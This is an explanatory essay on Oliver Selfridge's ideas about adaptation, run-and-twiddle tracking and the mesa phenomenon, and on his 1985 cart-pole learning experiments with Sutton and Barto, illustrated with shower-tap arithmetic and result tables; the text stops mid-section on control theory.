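# Oliver Selfridge on adaptation and tracking, and his 1985 robotics paper with Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto

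## The three researchers and the ideas they started from

Oliver Selfridge (1926–2008) was one of the founders of artificial intelligence and spent most of his career studying how machines could learn. He came to think that much intelligent behaviour consists of following something that moves. A dog follows a scent trail, a driver keeps adjusting the steering as the road bends, and people revise their goals as their circumstances change. Selfridge used "adaptation" to mean a change of behaviour that improves a system's relation to its environment, judged by some measure of worth. One form of adaptation is tracking a moving optimum, which means readjusting behaviour as the best setting changes.

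He set out these ideas in a monograph, *Tracking and Trailing*, whose draft is dated 1978, and in a short chapter in 1984. In 1985 he and two younger researchers, Sutton and Barto, applied some of them in computer simulations. *Training and Tracking in Robotics* describes a program that learned to keep a pole upright on a moving cart and then adapted to changes in the pole, the cart's motor and the track.

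### How they came to work together

Selfridge studied mathematics at MIT and stayed on as a graduate student of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He left without an advanced degree. In 1951, according to his obituary in the Vineyard Gazette, he joined MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where his group did early work on getting machines to read Morse code. He hired Marvin Minsky there for a summer, who also became a founder of artificial intelligence.

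In *Pandemonium*, his best-known work from the Lincoln years, Selfridge (1959) described a pattern recogniser made of many small programs, which he called demons. In a version that reads letters, each low-level demon checks for one feature, such as a horizontal bar. At the next level, one demon for each letter of the alphabet adds up the features that count towards its letter and "shouts" in proportion to the total. A last demon picks the loudest. Selfridge had the demons work in parallel because data is often easier to handle that way, and because a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. Easy modification helps with learning, because a program can change the weight that one demon gives to one feature, check whether it now reads more letters correctly, and keep or undo the change. In 2006, late in his life, Selfridge ruefully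 said of the design that "people like it, but nobody uses it", in a conversation that the researcher Phil Husbands later published as *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*.

In 1975 Selfridge moved to Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in the Boston area, and he drafted *Tracking and Trailing* while working there. In 1983 he became chief scientist at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company, in Waltham, Massachusetts. There he helped set up a group that applied machine learning to telecommunications.

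Barto and Sutton met at the University of Massachusetts Amherst through Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force. Klopf hypothesized that neurons are hedonists, each acting to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. He persuaded the Air Force to fund a project at Amherst to find out whether the idea had merit, and Barto, who had a doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan, joined it as a postdoctoral researcher. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with the pair in Communications of the ACM, Sutton recalled finding Klopf's work in the library as a psychology student at Stanford and writing to him. Klopf met him and suggested that he apply to Amherst. Sutton arrived about a year after the project began and became Barto's first doctoral student. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive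 Intelligence* (1981), Barto and Sutton reported to the Air Force's Avionics Laboratory on the project's first three years. They later dedicated their textbook to Klopf's memory.

Sutton finished his doctorate in 1984 and became Selfridge's colleague at GTE, where he stayed for nine years and led a project on neural networks. He probably joined the group that Selfridge had helped to start, though it is unclear who recruited whom. Barto, who had supervised Sutton, remained at Amherst. The Avionics Laboratory was again among the funders of the 1985 paper. Five years later, Sutton and Selfridge both contributed to *Connectionist Learning Control at GTE Laboratories* (Franklin, Sutton and colleagues, 1990), which described the company's research. Sutton and Barto received the 2024 Turing Award for the work on reinforcement learning they had begun at Amherst.

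The two sides of this collaboration had separately reached much the same complaint. Klopf thought that machine learning had narrowed to pattern recognition and neglected agents that act and learn from what happens. Selfridge, who had helped to invent pattern recognition, also thought the field had dropped the important part. He told Husbands that researchers turned away from learning and adaptation in the late 1960s because they thought the subject was too hard.

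### Learning from evaluation

In an unfamiliar shower with one unmarked tap, you don't know which way makes the water hotter and which makes it colder. So you turn the tap a little, wait, and notice whether the water feels better or worse.

Your sense of comfort here serves as an evaluation function, the measure by which a system judges how well it is doing. Selfridge also called it the system's purpose. If the ideal temperature is 38 °C, one simple evaluation function for water at temperature *T* is

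score = −|*T* − 38|

so that perfect water scores 0 and water ten degrees off scores −10. The score has no direction in it. Water at 28 °C and water at 48 °C both score −10, although the first calls for more heat and the second for less.

The natural way to use such a score is hill climbing, which means trying a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and otherwise undoing it and trying another. In *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, Barto compares this to walking up a hill by choosing each step so that it leads uphill from the current spot. The walker needs no map, but stops wherever every nearby step leads down, which may be the top of a small hill when there is a much higher peak elsewhere.

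Reinforcement learning includes this kind of search and adds memory to it. A reinforcement learner acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked, without ever being told the correct action. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the learner also connects the actions that worked to the situations in which they worked, which plain hill climbing doesn't do. A hill climber would search for the right tap setting afresh every morning, while a reinforcement learner would learn one setting for this shower and another for the shower at the gym, and after a while would hardly need to search.

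Now suppose the pipe is long and the water takes ten seconds to respond. You turn the tap four times in those ten seconds, twice each way, and then the water scalds you. Working out which turn was to blame is an example of the credit assignment problem, which is to find which of many earlier decisions caused a later success or failure. Barto traces the name to a 1961 paper by Minsky. Arthur Samuel had already met the problem in the 1950s in his checkers program, since dozens of moves may separate a blunder from the defeat it causes. His program predicted the outcome from each position and adjusted every prediction towards the ones that came after it, so that it rated a bad position as bad long before the game ended. In his doctoral research, Sutton refined this approach into what he called temporal-difference learning. In the shower, you would learn that a certain gurgle in the pipe comes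 before scalding water, and then treat the gurgle itself as a penalty. Because the gurgle comes sooner than the scald, fewer turns of the tap could have caused it.

### The mesa phenomenon

Hill climbing relies on small changes making performance better or worse, and in some tasks they rarely do. Minsky and Selfridge raised this difficulty in "Learning in random nets", a paper in the 1961 proceedings of a London symposium on information theory. They called it the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped, steep-sided hills of the American Southwest. Performance stays flat over most settings and changes abruptly at an edge, so small changes give the learner no guidance. This is likely to arise in networks of neuron-like parts with random connections, because a small change to one connection only occasionally affects whether the network gets an answer right.

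The shower example can illustrate the effect if the tap has nine positions. The figures below are invented. The graded score is the one defined above, and the pass-or-fail score is 1 for water between 33 and 43 °C and 0 otherwise.

| Tap setting | Water (°C) | Graded score | Pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | −24 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −16 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | −12 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | −8 | 0 |
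| 5 | 34 | −4 | 1 |
| 6 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 42 | −4 | 1 |
| 8 | 46 | −8 | 0 |

With the graded score, a step up from setting 2 to 3 raises the score from −16 to −12, and a step down to 1 lowers it to −20, so a single trial in either direction shows the learner which way to go. With the pass-or-fail score, settings 1, 2 and 3 all earn 0, so the learner finds out nothing from trying them. Settings 5, 6 and 7 all earn 1, so the learner also has no reason to prefer ideal water to tolerable water.

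The missing slope slows learning by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose each learner picks a direction at random for every trial, and the one with the graded score steps back whenever the score drops. Half its trials go the right way, so it needs about 6 trials on average to climb the three steps from setting 2 to setting 5. The learner with the pass-or-fail score can only wander at random. For a random walk that starts at setting *x* and turns back at zero, the average number of steps to reach setting *N* is *N*² − *x*², which here is 25 − 4 = 21. That is still manageable, but if the tap is ten times finer, so that the walk runs from setting 20 to setting 50, the graded learner needs about 60 trials and the wandering one needs 2,100. The number of trials grows in proportion to the distance with a graded score, but with the square of the distance in a random walk. Bigger steps would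 cross the flat ground sooner, but the learner would then be guessing rather than climbing.

Selfridge, Sutton and Barto cited the 1961 paper because the mesa phenomenon applied to their own task. Their pole-balancing program received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track, and they wrote that such pass-or-fail systems are always subject to the phenomenon. They wanted feedback that would let a system get "better and better" instead of merely satisfying a set of constraints.

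### Servomechanisms and hill climbers

Many machines have more information to work with than a slope. A servomechanism is a controller that measures the gap between the actual and desired values of some quantity and acts to close it. This gap, or error, has a known sign. A servomechanism fitted to the shower could have a thermometer, a target of 38 °C and the information that each setting adds 4 degrees. If the water is at 26 °C at setting 3, the error is +12 degrees. The servomechanism divides 12 by 4 and turns the tap up three settings, reaching the target in one adjustment.

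A hill climber at setting 3 has only its score of −12 to guide it. It might try setting 2, get a worse score, go back, and then move up through 4, 5 and 6. It must also try 7 and get a worse score before it can settle on 6. That takes five trials, two of them mistakes, while the servomechanism needed only one move.

The servomechanism is fast because someone has already set which way it should turn the tap for hotter water. If a plumber swaps the pipes, the same error of +12 makes it turn the tap towards cold. The error grows, so the next turn is larger, and the tap ends up against its stop with cold water coming out. After the same swap, the hill climber takes one step in the wrong direction and then reverses.

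Barto thinks confusion over this difference held the field back for years. Computing an error, in the engineer's sense, requires knowing what the output should have been, but an output can be evaluated without that knowledge, just as a film critic can dislike a film without knowing how to fix it. Yet the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who devised an influential error-correcting method in 1960, described it as trial and error. Barto believes many researchers thought they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were really studying error correction, and that this is partly why so few people worked on trial-and-error learning.

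The two kinds of machine can also work together, one inside the other. Selfridge's example, in his conversation with Husbands, was the control of a finger. A loop of nerves between the spinal cord and the finger muscle acts as a servomechanism. The motor cortex adjusts the loop's gain, which is how strongly the loop responds to a given error, rather than moving the muscle directly. "It's adaptation all the way down", he said. The loop has a signed error to work from, but whatever sets the gain usually has to experiment, because a clumsy movement doesn't show whether the gain was too high or too low.

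The hill climber also has to keep experimenting. If the boiler cools during the shower, the best tap setting moves, and a hill climber that stopped trying changes once it reached setting 6 would stay there while the water went cold. Small wrong moves seem wasteful while the best setting stays the same, but they are the only way to find out that it has changed. This is why Selfridge distrusted talk of optimising. "We don't optimize, we improve," he told Husbands, because speaking of "the best" implies a static universe.

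## Tracking and Trailing: simple rules for finding, following and adjusting

### Run and twiddle

Selfridge took his basic rule for improving from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. Biologists who tracked single bacteria in the early 1970s called these two movements runs and twiddles. Selfridge's rule, which he named "run and twiddle", is to keep going while things improve and otherwise change direction at random.

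The bacterium is so short that the concentration of food is nearly the same at both ends, so it senses change over time by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a stronger solution of a chemical that attracts them. The new solution was equally strong everywhere, but for a while the bacteria swam smoothly, as they do when heading towards food.

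The rule has two settings, P1 and P2. In *Tracking and Trailing*, P1 is the chance of twiddling at each step when things are improving, and P2 is the chance when they are not. The rule climbs as long as P1 is smaller than P2. Selfridge's 1984 chapter, "Some Themes and Primitives in Ill-Defined Systems", swaps the two labels.

You can work out how fast it climbs in the simplest case, a walker on a straight slope who turns round at every twiddle. Let P1 be 0.1 and P2 be 0.5. An uphill run then lasts 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average, and a downhill run lasts 1/0.5 = 2 steps. One run of each kind takes 12 steps and gains 8, so the walker drifts uphill by two thirds of a step for every step taken. In general,

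drift = (P2 − P1) / (P1 + P2)

If the walker tosses a coin at each twiddle instead of always turning round, half the twiddles change nothing. The walker then goes twice as far in each direction before turning, but its drift stays the same.

On a hillside the walker has more directions available, and most of the uphill ones slant across the slope. If the slope is even, a step in a random uphill direction gains on average 2/π, or about 0.64, of what a step straight up would gain, which cuts the drift from 0.67 to 0.42 of a step. In open water, where the bacterium can also go up and down, the factor is a half, so it still drifts a third of a step toward the food even though it can't tell which way the food is.

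### Noise and moving targets

Real measurements are noisy, so a walker will sometimes turn back when it should have kept going. Selfridge simulated 40 organisms that used run and twiddle under heavy noise, and they still climbed. Each simulated organism is little more than a position, a direction and a rule for when to twiddle, with no body and no competitors.

The walker on the straight slope shows why noise does so little harm. Suppose that its sense of whether things have improved is wrong with probability *q*. The drift then becomes

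drift = (1 − 2*q*) × (P2 − P1) / (P1 + P2)

If the sense is wrong 40% of the time, the drift falls from 0.67 to 0.13. After a hundred steps the average walker is about 13 steps higher, although roughly one walker in five is still below its starting point. After a thousand steps almost none are. Noise slows the climb but stops it only when *q* reaches a half, because the readings are then worthless.

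The drift also limits how well the rule can track a moving optimum. If the top of the slope moves away by half a step for every step the walker takes, the walker with accurate readings keeps up because it drifts at 0.67. The walker whose readings are wrong 40% of the time falls further behind.

In another simulation, Selfridge compared two ways of following a target. The one that always took a step of the same size held up better as the noise grew, probably because a fixed step limits the error from any one bad reading. Suppose a target is 2 metres to your left, and a faulty reading puts it 20 metres to your right. If you go wherever the reading points, you end up 22 metres from the target. If you always take a one-metre step, you end up 3 metres from it and can recover quickly. However, you will fall behind a target that covers more than a metre per step.

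### Following a trail and heading for a goal

Unlike a hill, which gives some guidance wherever you stand on it, a trail is narrow, with nothing to detect on either side. Selfridge divided trail following into search, following and recovery, and illustrated these phases with the silk moth. The female releases a scent that the wind carries in a long, thin plume, and a male may pick it up far downwind.

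While the male is searching, he can't compare one place with another because none of them smells of anything. This is the flat ground of the mesa phenomenon, and he can only cover distance until he runs into the plume. Moving across the wind is a good way to do this, because the plume stretches along the wind and is much easier to hit from the side.

Once the moth smells the scent, he heads upwind. He has an advantage over the bacterium because the wind gives him a direction, so he needs the scent only to decide whether to keep going.

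Sooner or later the male moth loses the plume, because the wind shifts or he strays out of the side of it. He then swings from side to side across the wind until he finds it again. This is easier than the original search because he was in the plume a moment ago, so it must be close by, and short sweeps make sense before long ones. His behaviour still resembles run and twiddle, since he keeps going while the signal is good and varies his path when it isn't, but his variation is much better organised than a random turn.

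Selfridge contrasted run and twiddle with his "A to B" strategy, which is to head for a goal that you can see from afar. If you can see a church tower across the fields, you can walk towards it and correct your course when you drift, without wandering about to check whether you are getting closer. A servomechanism similarly uses the sign of an error to correct it.

A to B is faster where it works. For a goal 300 steps away, it takes about 300 steps, while run and twiddle with the settings above would need about 700 on an even hillside. But A to B requires the goal to be in view, and an obstacle such as a river can stop it. Run and twiddle works even when the goal is hidden by fog. People often use both on the same trip. You might drive to a friend's street using a map, then cruise around looking for somewhere to park.

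The difference matters for Selfridge's larger argument because many goals have no visible location. Nobody can see the best setting of a shower tap by looking at it. You have to try settings, so run and twiddle is the right rule for adjusting a control.

### Adjusting the control itself

The most important step in *Tracking and Trailing* is to apply the same rules to a control's own settings. For example, somebody has to choose the gain of a servomechanism, and Selfridge proposed that the system find it by running and twiddling, as the bacterium finds food. He applied the idea to the control's response time, the size of its exploratory jitter, and even its evaluation function.

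The shower servomechanism illustrates gain. Suppose the water starts 12 degrees too cold. With a gain of 1, the controller's first adjustment is meant to remove the whole error, while with a gain of 0.5 each adjustment is meant to remove half the remaining error. With a gain above 1, the controller overshoots. To judge a gain, you can add up the sizes of all the errors, including the first, until the water settles.

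| Gain | Errors after the first three adjustments (°C) | Total of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9, 6.75, 5.06 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 3, 0.75, 0.19 | 16 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| 1.25 | −3, 0.75, −0.19 | 16 |
| 1.5 | −6, 3, −1.5 | 24 |

A second controller could start with a gain of 0.25 and raise it by 0.25 at a time. The total falls from 48 to 24, 16 and then 12, so the controller keeps raising the gain. At 1.25 the total rises to 16, so it returns to 1. It does this without a model of the plumbing. If limescale later halves the effect of each turn of the tap, the best gain becomes 2, and the second controller can reach it from 1 by the same rule. But it has to work more slowly than the first, because it can evaluate a gain only after a whole series of adjustments.

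Response time involves a different compromise, because averaging more readings reduces the effect of noise but delays the controller's reaction. If single readings are typically off by 4 degrees and the water temperature drifts by half a degree between readings, averaging the last 5 gives the smallest total error from noise and delay. If the drift slows to a twentieth of a degree, averaging the last 24 is best. No fixed response time suits both conditions, so a system that meets both has to be able to change it.

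Exploratory jitter is the constant small variation that lets a hill climber detect when the best setting has moved. Suppose the score falls by the square of the distance from the best setting, and the system tries settings a distance *j* to either side of its current one. On average, the trials score *j*² lower than the current setting. If the best setting has moved by *d*, the two trials differ in score by 4*dj*. Doubling the jitter doubles this difference but quadruples the average loss. Large jitter is useful when the world is changing quickly or the readings are noisy, and mostly wasteful when the world is calm.

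P1 and P2 are settings too, and Selfridge also simulated adjusting them. He started with 14 organisms and followed their descendants for ten generations, during which the population moved towards low P1 and high P2. The formula for drift shows why these values do well. An organism with both settings at 0.3 doesn't climb at all, one with 0.1 and 0.5 climbs at 0.67, and one with 0.05 and 0.9 climbs at 0.89. Selfridge called this simulation an example more than an experiment, and he was right, because in a population of 14, luck alone can shift the average a good deal in ten generations.

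### Goals that adapt

Selfridge claimed that the evaluation function should itself adapt, under a higher-level evaluation. He suggested that in living things this higher-level evaluation might be survival.

A runner might judge every training session by speed. She gets faster for a month and then injures herself. After a second injury, she starts judging sessions by whether she can run again the next day. She has changed her evaluation function because the old one was bad for her health. Within a session, she still does what the bacterium does and keeps going while her current measure improves.

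The higher level prevents a system that can change its own measure from simply choosing an easy one. A shower controller, for example, could always get a perfect score by setting its target to whatever temperature the water already is. But if the higher-level measure is the comfort of the person in the shower, that change counts as a failure because the person would still be cold.

This moves the problem up a level, and the top-level measure has to stay fixed or the system has no reason to prefer one change to another. Survival is a natural choice for that measure, but it is a poor signal for an individual to learn from. It is pass or fail, so it produces a mesa, and an animal that fails can't try again. Evolution avoids this problem by comparing many animals. Some leave more offspring than others, which gives a graded score for the population even though each animal only lives or dies. An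 individual animal needs measures that give faster feedback, such as hunger and pain, and these are useful only to the extent that they track survival. Selfridge's proposal is most plausible where a system can test its lower-level measure against the higher one often enough to correct it, as the runner can.

### Where the rules fail

Selfridge admitted several limits, one of which is that the walker, like any hill climber, can get stuck on a false peak. Run and twiddle partly protects against this because the walker doesn't always turn back at the first step down. With P2 at 0.5, a quarter of downhill runs last at least three steps, which is enough to cross a small dip, but only one in 512 lasts ten. Raising P2 to 0.9 makes the walker quicker on a smooth slope, but then only one downhill run in a hundred lasts even three steps. The settings that the simulated population drifted towards would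 therefore work poorly on rougher ground.

He also acknowledged that the rule is not guaranteed to work in two dimensions. A walker going the wrong way on a line can correct itself by turning round, but in a plane a twiddle may replace one bad direction with another. The problem is worst on a narrow, gently rising ridge, where nearly every direction leads down the sides and the walker may twiddle many times before it happens to set off along the top.

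The system's actions must also be relevant to its environment. If you try to warm the shower by flicking the light switch, the water will still get warmer or colder from time to time, and run and twiddle will respond as if the switch had caused those changes. No choice of P1 and P2 fixes this. The rule improves how the system uses relevant actions, but someone or something has to supply them first, and Selfridge's simple models start with them already in place.

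Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, complained more generally that interest in adaptation leads to ad hoc tinkering. Selfridge disputed this. The complaint is partly fair, since a researcher can always add another adjustable setting and report that the program now works. But the alternative is often worse. An engineer usually chooses a fixed controller's gain by trying values until one works, which is also tinkering, and the gain then stays the same when the pipes fur up, whereas an adaptive system keeps adjusting. Run and twiddle is hardly ad hoc, because the same two-number rule applies to both the bacterium's swimming and the choice of a gain. Winston's complaint applies better to the choice of what to make adjustable, which the rule doesn't cover.

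### How the work was published

Selfridge drafted *Tracking and Trailing* for a 1979 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, the biology laboratory on Long Island. Its subtitle, "Adaptation in movement strategies", suits that audience, though the argument about control settings goes well beyond movement.

The 1984 chapter also began at a meeting. It appeared in *Adaptive Control of Ill-Defined Systems*, which Selfridge edited with Edwina Rissland and Michael Arbib. The book contains the proceedings of a NATO research institute held in Moretonhampstead, Devon, in June 1981. The chapter cites a 1983 Bradford Books edition of *Tracking and Trailing*, so Selfridge must have revised at least his references after the meeting.

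That edition almost certainly never appeared. Bibliographies compiled decades later still list the monograph as an unpublished Bolt Beranek and Newman report, and the 1983 date probably comes from a plan that fell through. The chapter was published, but it is only six pages long.

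## The 1985 pole-balancing experiments

### The task

Selfridge's simulated organisms got a reading at every step, but in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* he and his colleagues studied a problem with much scarcer feedback. They simulated a cart that runs along a 4.8-metre track and carries a one-metre pole, hinged so that it can fall only along the line of the track. Every fiftieth of a second, a controller must push the cart left or right with a force of exactly 10 newtons. The pole counts as fallen once it tips past 12 degrees, which takes about nine pushes if it starts upright and the controller always pushes the same way.

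According to Cruz (1985), in *An Application of Adaptive Learning to Malfunction Recovery*, a researcher named Donaldson devised the pole-balancing task in 1960, along with a machine that learned by comparing its movements with those of a human teacher. Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith also used a teacher in 1964, but Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers's 1968 program, BOXES, learned without one. It divided the possible states of the cart and pole into regions, or boxes. For each box it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it chose the push with the better record.

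The system's state is described by the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Selfridge and colleagues divided these four variables into ranges that combine into 162 regions. The learning program has to find the right push for each region, and it receives a signal only when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track. Credit assignment is hard because if the pole falls after five seconds, any of 250 pushes may have caused the fall.

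Each trial began with the cart at rest in the middle of the track and the pole upright, and ended at the first failure. The program succeeded when it completed a trial of 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes of simulated time. Selfridge and colleagues measured learning by the number of failures before that trial, which was typically about 70.

### How the program learned

The learning program came from *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). The 1985 paper refers readers to an appendix for the algorithm, but its three published pages don't include one, so the equations below follow the 1983 version.

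The program has two parts, each of which keeps one number for every region. One part chooses the pushes, and its number *w* is positive where it favours pushing right and negative where it favours pushing left. The other part predicts failure, and its number *v* starts at zero and becomes more negative in regions that tend to lead to failure soon. Researchers now call this design an actor-critic architecture, the name its inventors used in their retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

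At each step the program does the following:

1. It takes *w* for the current region, adds a little random noise, and pushes right if the result is zero or more and left otherwise.

2. It updates two traces for every region, which are fading records of recent events. The trace *a* records how recently the system was in the region. The trace *e* records how recently the program pushed there, and in which direction:

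   *a* ← 0.8*a* + 0.2*x*

   *e* ← 0.9*e* + 0.1*xy*

Here *x* is 1 for the region where the program has just pushed and 0 for all the others, and *y* is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left.

3. It compares its prediction for the new region with its prediction for the old one:

   feedback = *r* + 0.95 × *v*(new region) − *v*(old region)

   The failure signal *r* is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise. On failure there is no new region, so the middle term is 0.

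4. It adjusts both numbers for every region, using two constants, α and β, that set the speed of learning:

   *w* ← *w* + α × feedback × *e*

   *v* ← *v* + β × feedback × *a*

A small example shows how the predictions supply feedback before a failure. Suppose that region A leads to region B, and that the pole usually falls from B. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the traces and let each prediction change by half the feedback. In the first trial the system moves from A to B and then fails. The feedback at the failure is −1, so the prediction for B falls to −0.5. In the second trial, the move from A to B gives

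0 + 0.95 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.475

so the program gets a penalty for its push in A while the pole is still up. If its next push takes the system from B to a region with a prediction of 0, the feedback is 0 + 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. The program has earned a reward for a rescue, although the task itself only ever gives penalties.

The traces spread each piece of feedback over the last few pushes. The trace of a push halves about every seven steps, or an eighth of a second, so it has almost vanished after two seconds. Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, explains that a program without predictions would have to compromise on the length of its traces. Long traces spread the blame too thinly over many pushes, while short ones miss the early push that caused the trouble. Predictions ease this problem because the blame can move back from region to region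 over many trials. They may not be essential, however, since Anderson found in preliminary experiments on his own version of the task that a program with traces and no predictions could learn to perform relatively well.

The 162 regions make the task much easier. Anderson ran a similar program that received the four numbers directly and predicted failure from a weighted sum of them. After 500,000 steps it had failed about 30,000 times and was keeping the pole up for about 30 steps per trial. Anderson reported that the 1983 program averaged about 80,000 steps per trial after the same amount of experience. A good prediction is highest when the pole is upright and lower when it leans to either side. A weighted sum can't represent this pattern because it can only rise or fall steadily as the pole's angle changes, but a table can because it stores a separate number for each region.

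When Anderson added a middle layer that could learn its own features, the program learned to balance the pole, but only after about 10,000 failures. His trials started from random states, some of them nearly hopeless, and he left out the traces, so the comparison with the figure of 70 failures isn't exact. Still, that lower figure clearly depended heavily on a person's choice of regions.

### Heavier poles, shorter poles and shorter tracks

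Selfridge and colleagues first let the program master the standard task. They then changed the task and let the program continue from the numbers it had already learned. For comparison, they also started the program from scratch on each changed task. The table gives the average number of failures before success.

| Final task | Failures from scratch | Failures at each stage with earlier practice | Total with earlier practice |
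|---|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier (1 kg) | 86 | 68 on the standard pole, then 20 | 88 |
| Pole with two-thirds the length and mass | 119 | 67 on the standard pole, then 6 | 73 |
| Track 2 metres long | More than 250 | 64 at 4.8 m, 4 at 4 m, 9 at 3 m, then 5 at 2 m | 82 |

All three comparisons support the claim that a program that has already learned one task can adapt to a changed task faster than a new program can learn it. After the switch to the heavier pole, the experienced program failed 20 times, while a new program failed 86 times.

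The other claim is that practising an easier task first can help even if you only care about the harder one. Selfridge and colleagues called this directed training. To test the claim, you have to count the failures during practice as well. Practice didn't reduce the total for the heavier pole, which was 88 failures with practice and 86 without. The results for the shorter pole and the shorter track do support the claim, and on the shorter track practice cut the total by about two thirds.

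Anderson, who had helped with the experiments, explained that the old solution carried over because many states need the same push or the same prediction in both tasks. For example, if the pole is leaning right and falling right, the cart should go right whatever the pole weighs. He thought his own two-layer program might also carry over useful features to tasks that needed different pushes, but a year later, in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, he still listed this as untested.

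The shorter pole was harder to learn than the heavier one, perhaps because the pushes were a fixed size and could more easily knock it too far. According to the equations of motion, gravity accelerates both poles about 50% more than the standard pole at a given lean. But each push swings the heavier pole about 20% less than the standard one, and the shorter pole about 50% more.

The shorter track leaves less time to react. In the 1983 version, the outermost range of cart positions began 0.8 metres from the centre. If Selfridge and colleagues kept that boundary, this range shrank from 1.6 to 0.2 metres at each end. An untrained system would then have to learn to balance the pole and stay clear of the ends at the same time, whereas on the long track it could learn to balance first.

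It is unclear how much the intermediate tracks helped, because the paper has no result for a direct switch from 4.8 metres to 2 metres. A direct switch might have led to more or fewer failures than the 18 in the staged approach.

Counting failures also favours directed training, because each practice stage ends with a successful trial of 10,000 steps that doesn't count. The 2-metre sequence includes three of these extra trials, or 30,000 steps. It avoids about 168 failures, so it saves time only if the average failed trial lasts longer than about 180 steps. The number of failures is the right measure if a failure breaks a robot, but total time may matter more in a simulation, where a fall does no damage.

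### How reliable are the numbers?

Selfridge and colleagues reported only averages, not how many runs they made or how much the runs varied. But all three comparisons start with the standard task, and the averages for it are 68, 67 and 64 failures. If these came from separate sets of runs, chance shifted the averages by only a few failures, much less than the savings of 46 failures on the shorter pole and at least 168 on the shorter track. Results on harder tasks may vary more, but probably not by enough to explain such large differences.

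Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the training sequences, but other researchers have tested the 1983 program. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, showed that it could improve at balancing a real pendulum. Geva and Sitte (1993), in *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment*, measured its performance because most such methods lacked standard measurements. These studies are relevant to whether the program can learn to balance, but they don't test whether easier practice helps.

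The closest independent evidence on adaptation comes from Cruz, who built a similar program to fly a simulated aircraft in two dimensions. The program had 225 regions and chose among eight thrusters. After it had learned to fly, Cruz permanently disabled two thrusters, and it regained its skill. This supports the claim that such a program can adapt to an unexpected change, but again doesn't show that practising an easier task first saves effort.

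### A biased motor and a forbidden angle

In another experiment, Selfridge and colleagues made the cart's motor push with 12 newtons in one direction and 8 in the other, which roughly imitates a tilted track. If the controller pushed equally often in both directions, the cart would drift into the end of the track within about two seconds. To keep the cart in place, the controller has to push in the weaker direction about 60% of the time.

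The program learned to cope with the bias, but its solution worked poorly when Selfridge, Sutton and Barto reversed the motor. They then switched the bias back and forth several times, waiting each time until the program succeeded. Eventually it could balance the pole under either bias without failing. The paper gives no failure counts for this experiment.

The program had no way to sense which bias was in force, so it can't have learned a separate set of pushes for each. It must have found a single set that worked for both. The switching probably helped it do this. Failures change the set of pushes, so a set that works for only one bias gets changed after the next switch, while one that works for both tends to survive. In Selfridge's terms, the program tracked a moving optimum at first, then found a solution that worked without tracking.

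The last experiment changed the goal but not the apparatus. The program received a penalty, one tenth as large as the penalty for failure, whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical. This conflicted with the natural way to balance a pole, which is to keep it near vertical. The program still reduced the time the pole spent in that range from 22% to 8%. Selfridge and colleagues stressed that they had specified only what to avoid, and that the program had learned how to avoid it.

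When they raised the penalty, the program spent even less time near vertical but failed more often. The discount factor of 0.95 in the feedback equation shows why. Suppose the program pays the penalty at every step it spends in the forbidden zone. If it spends 8% of its time there, the expected future penalties add up to

0.1 × 0.08 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.16

compared with 1 for an immediate failure. With a penalty five times larger, the total would be 0.8. Hitting the end of the track would then cost only slightly more than carrying on, because a crash ends the trial and all the later penalties with it.

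### Three remedies for the mesa phenomenon

Selfridge and colleagues discussed three remedies for the flat scores that pass-or-fail feedback produces. One is the program's internal predictions, which turn a single signal at the end of a trial into a graded signal at almost every step. This works only once the predictions are roughly right. They all start at zero, and the program has to fail several times before it has a graded signal to follow.

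Directed training avoids the problem in another way, by starting the learner on an easier task. On a 2-metre track, nearly everything a beginner does quickly ends in failure, so it has little chance to find out which habits are better. It can reach a good solution more easily on a longer track, and that solution is close to one that works on a slightly shorter track. The trainer needs to know only which tasks are easier, which is often much easier to judge than which pushes are correct. However, the results with the heavier pole show that practising a task that seems easier may not help enough to be worthwhile.

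The remaining remedy is to give the system an ordered structure of purposes. It would first learn to avoid failure, then to keep the pole closer to vertical, then to keep it still, and finally to do all this with as little work as possible. A system that never fails would still have something to improve. Selfridge and colleagues only proposed this remedy, but their experiment with the forbidden angle shows why the order could matter. They added the penalty for the angle to the penalty for failure, so a large enough angle penalty could outweigh the one for failure. With ordered purposes, avoiding failure would always come before improving the angle. But the system has to experiment to improve the angle, and experiments sometimes make the pole fall.

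### Could control theory have done the same?

Selfridge and colleagues wrote that orthodox control theory didn't lend itself to their approach, because it has difficulty adjusting to unforeseen changes. This is a fair criticism of controllers that an engineer designs once from a fixed model. Anderson describes a standard solution to the pole-balancing task, in which the force is a weighted sum of the four state variables:

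force = *a* × position + *b* × speed + *c* × angle + *d* × rate of turn

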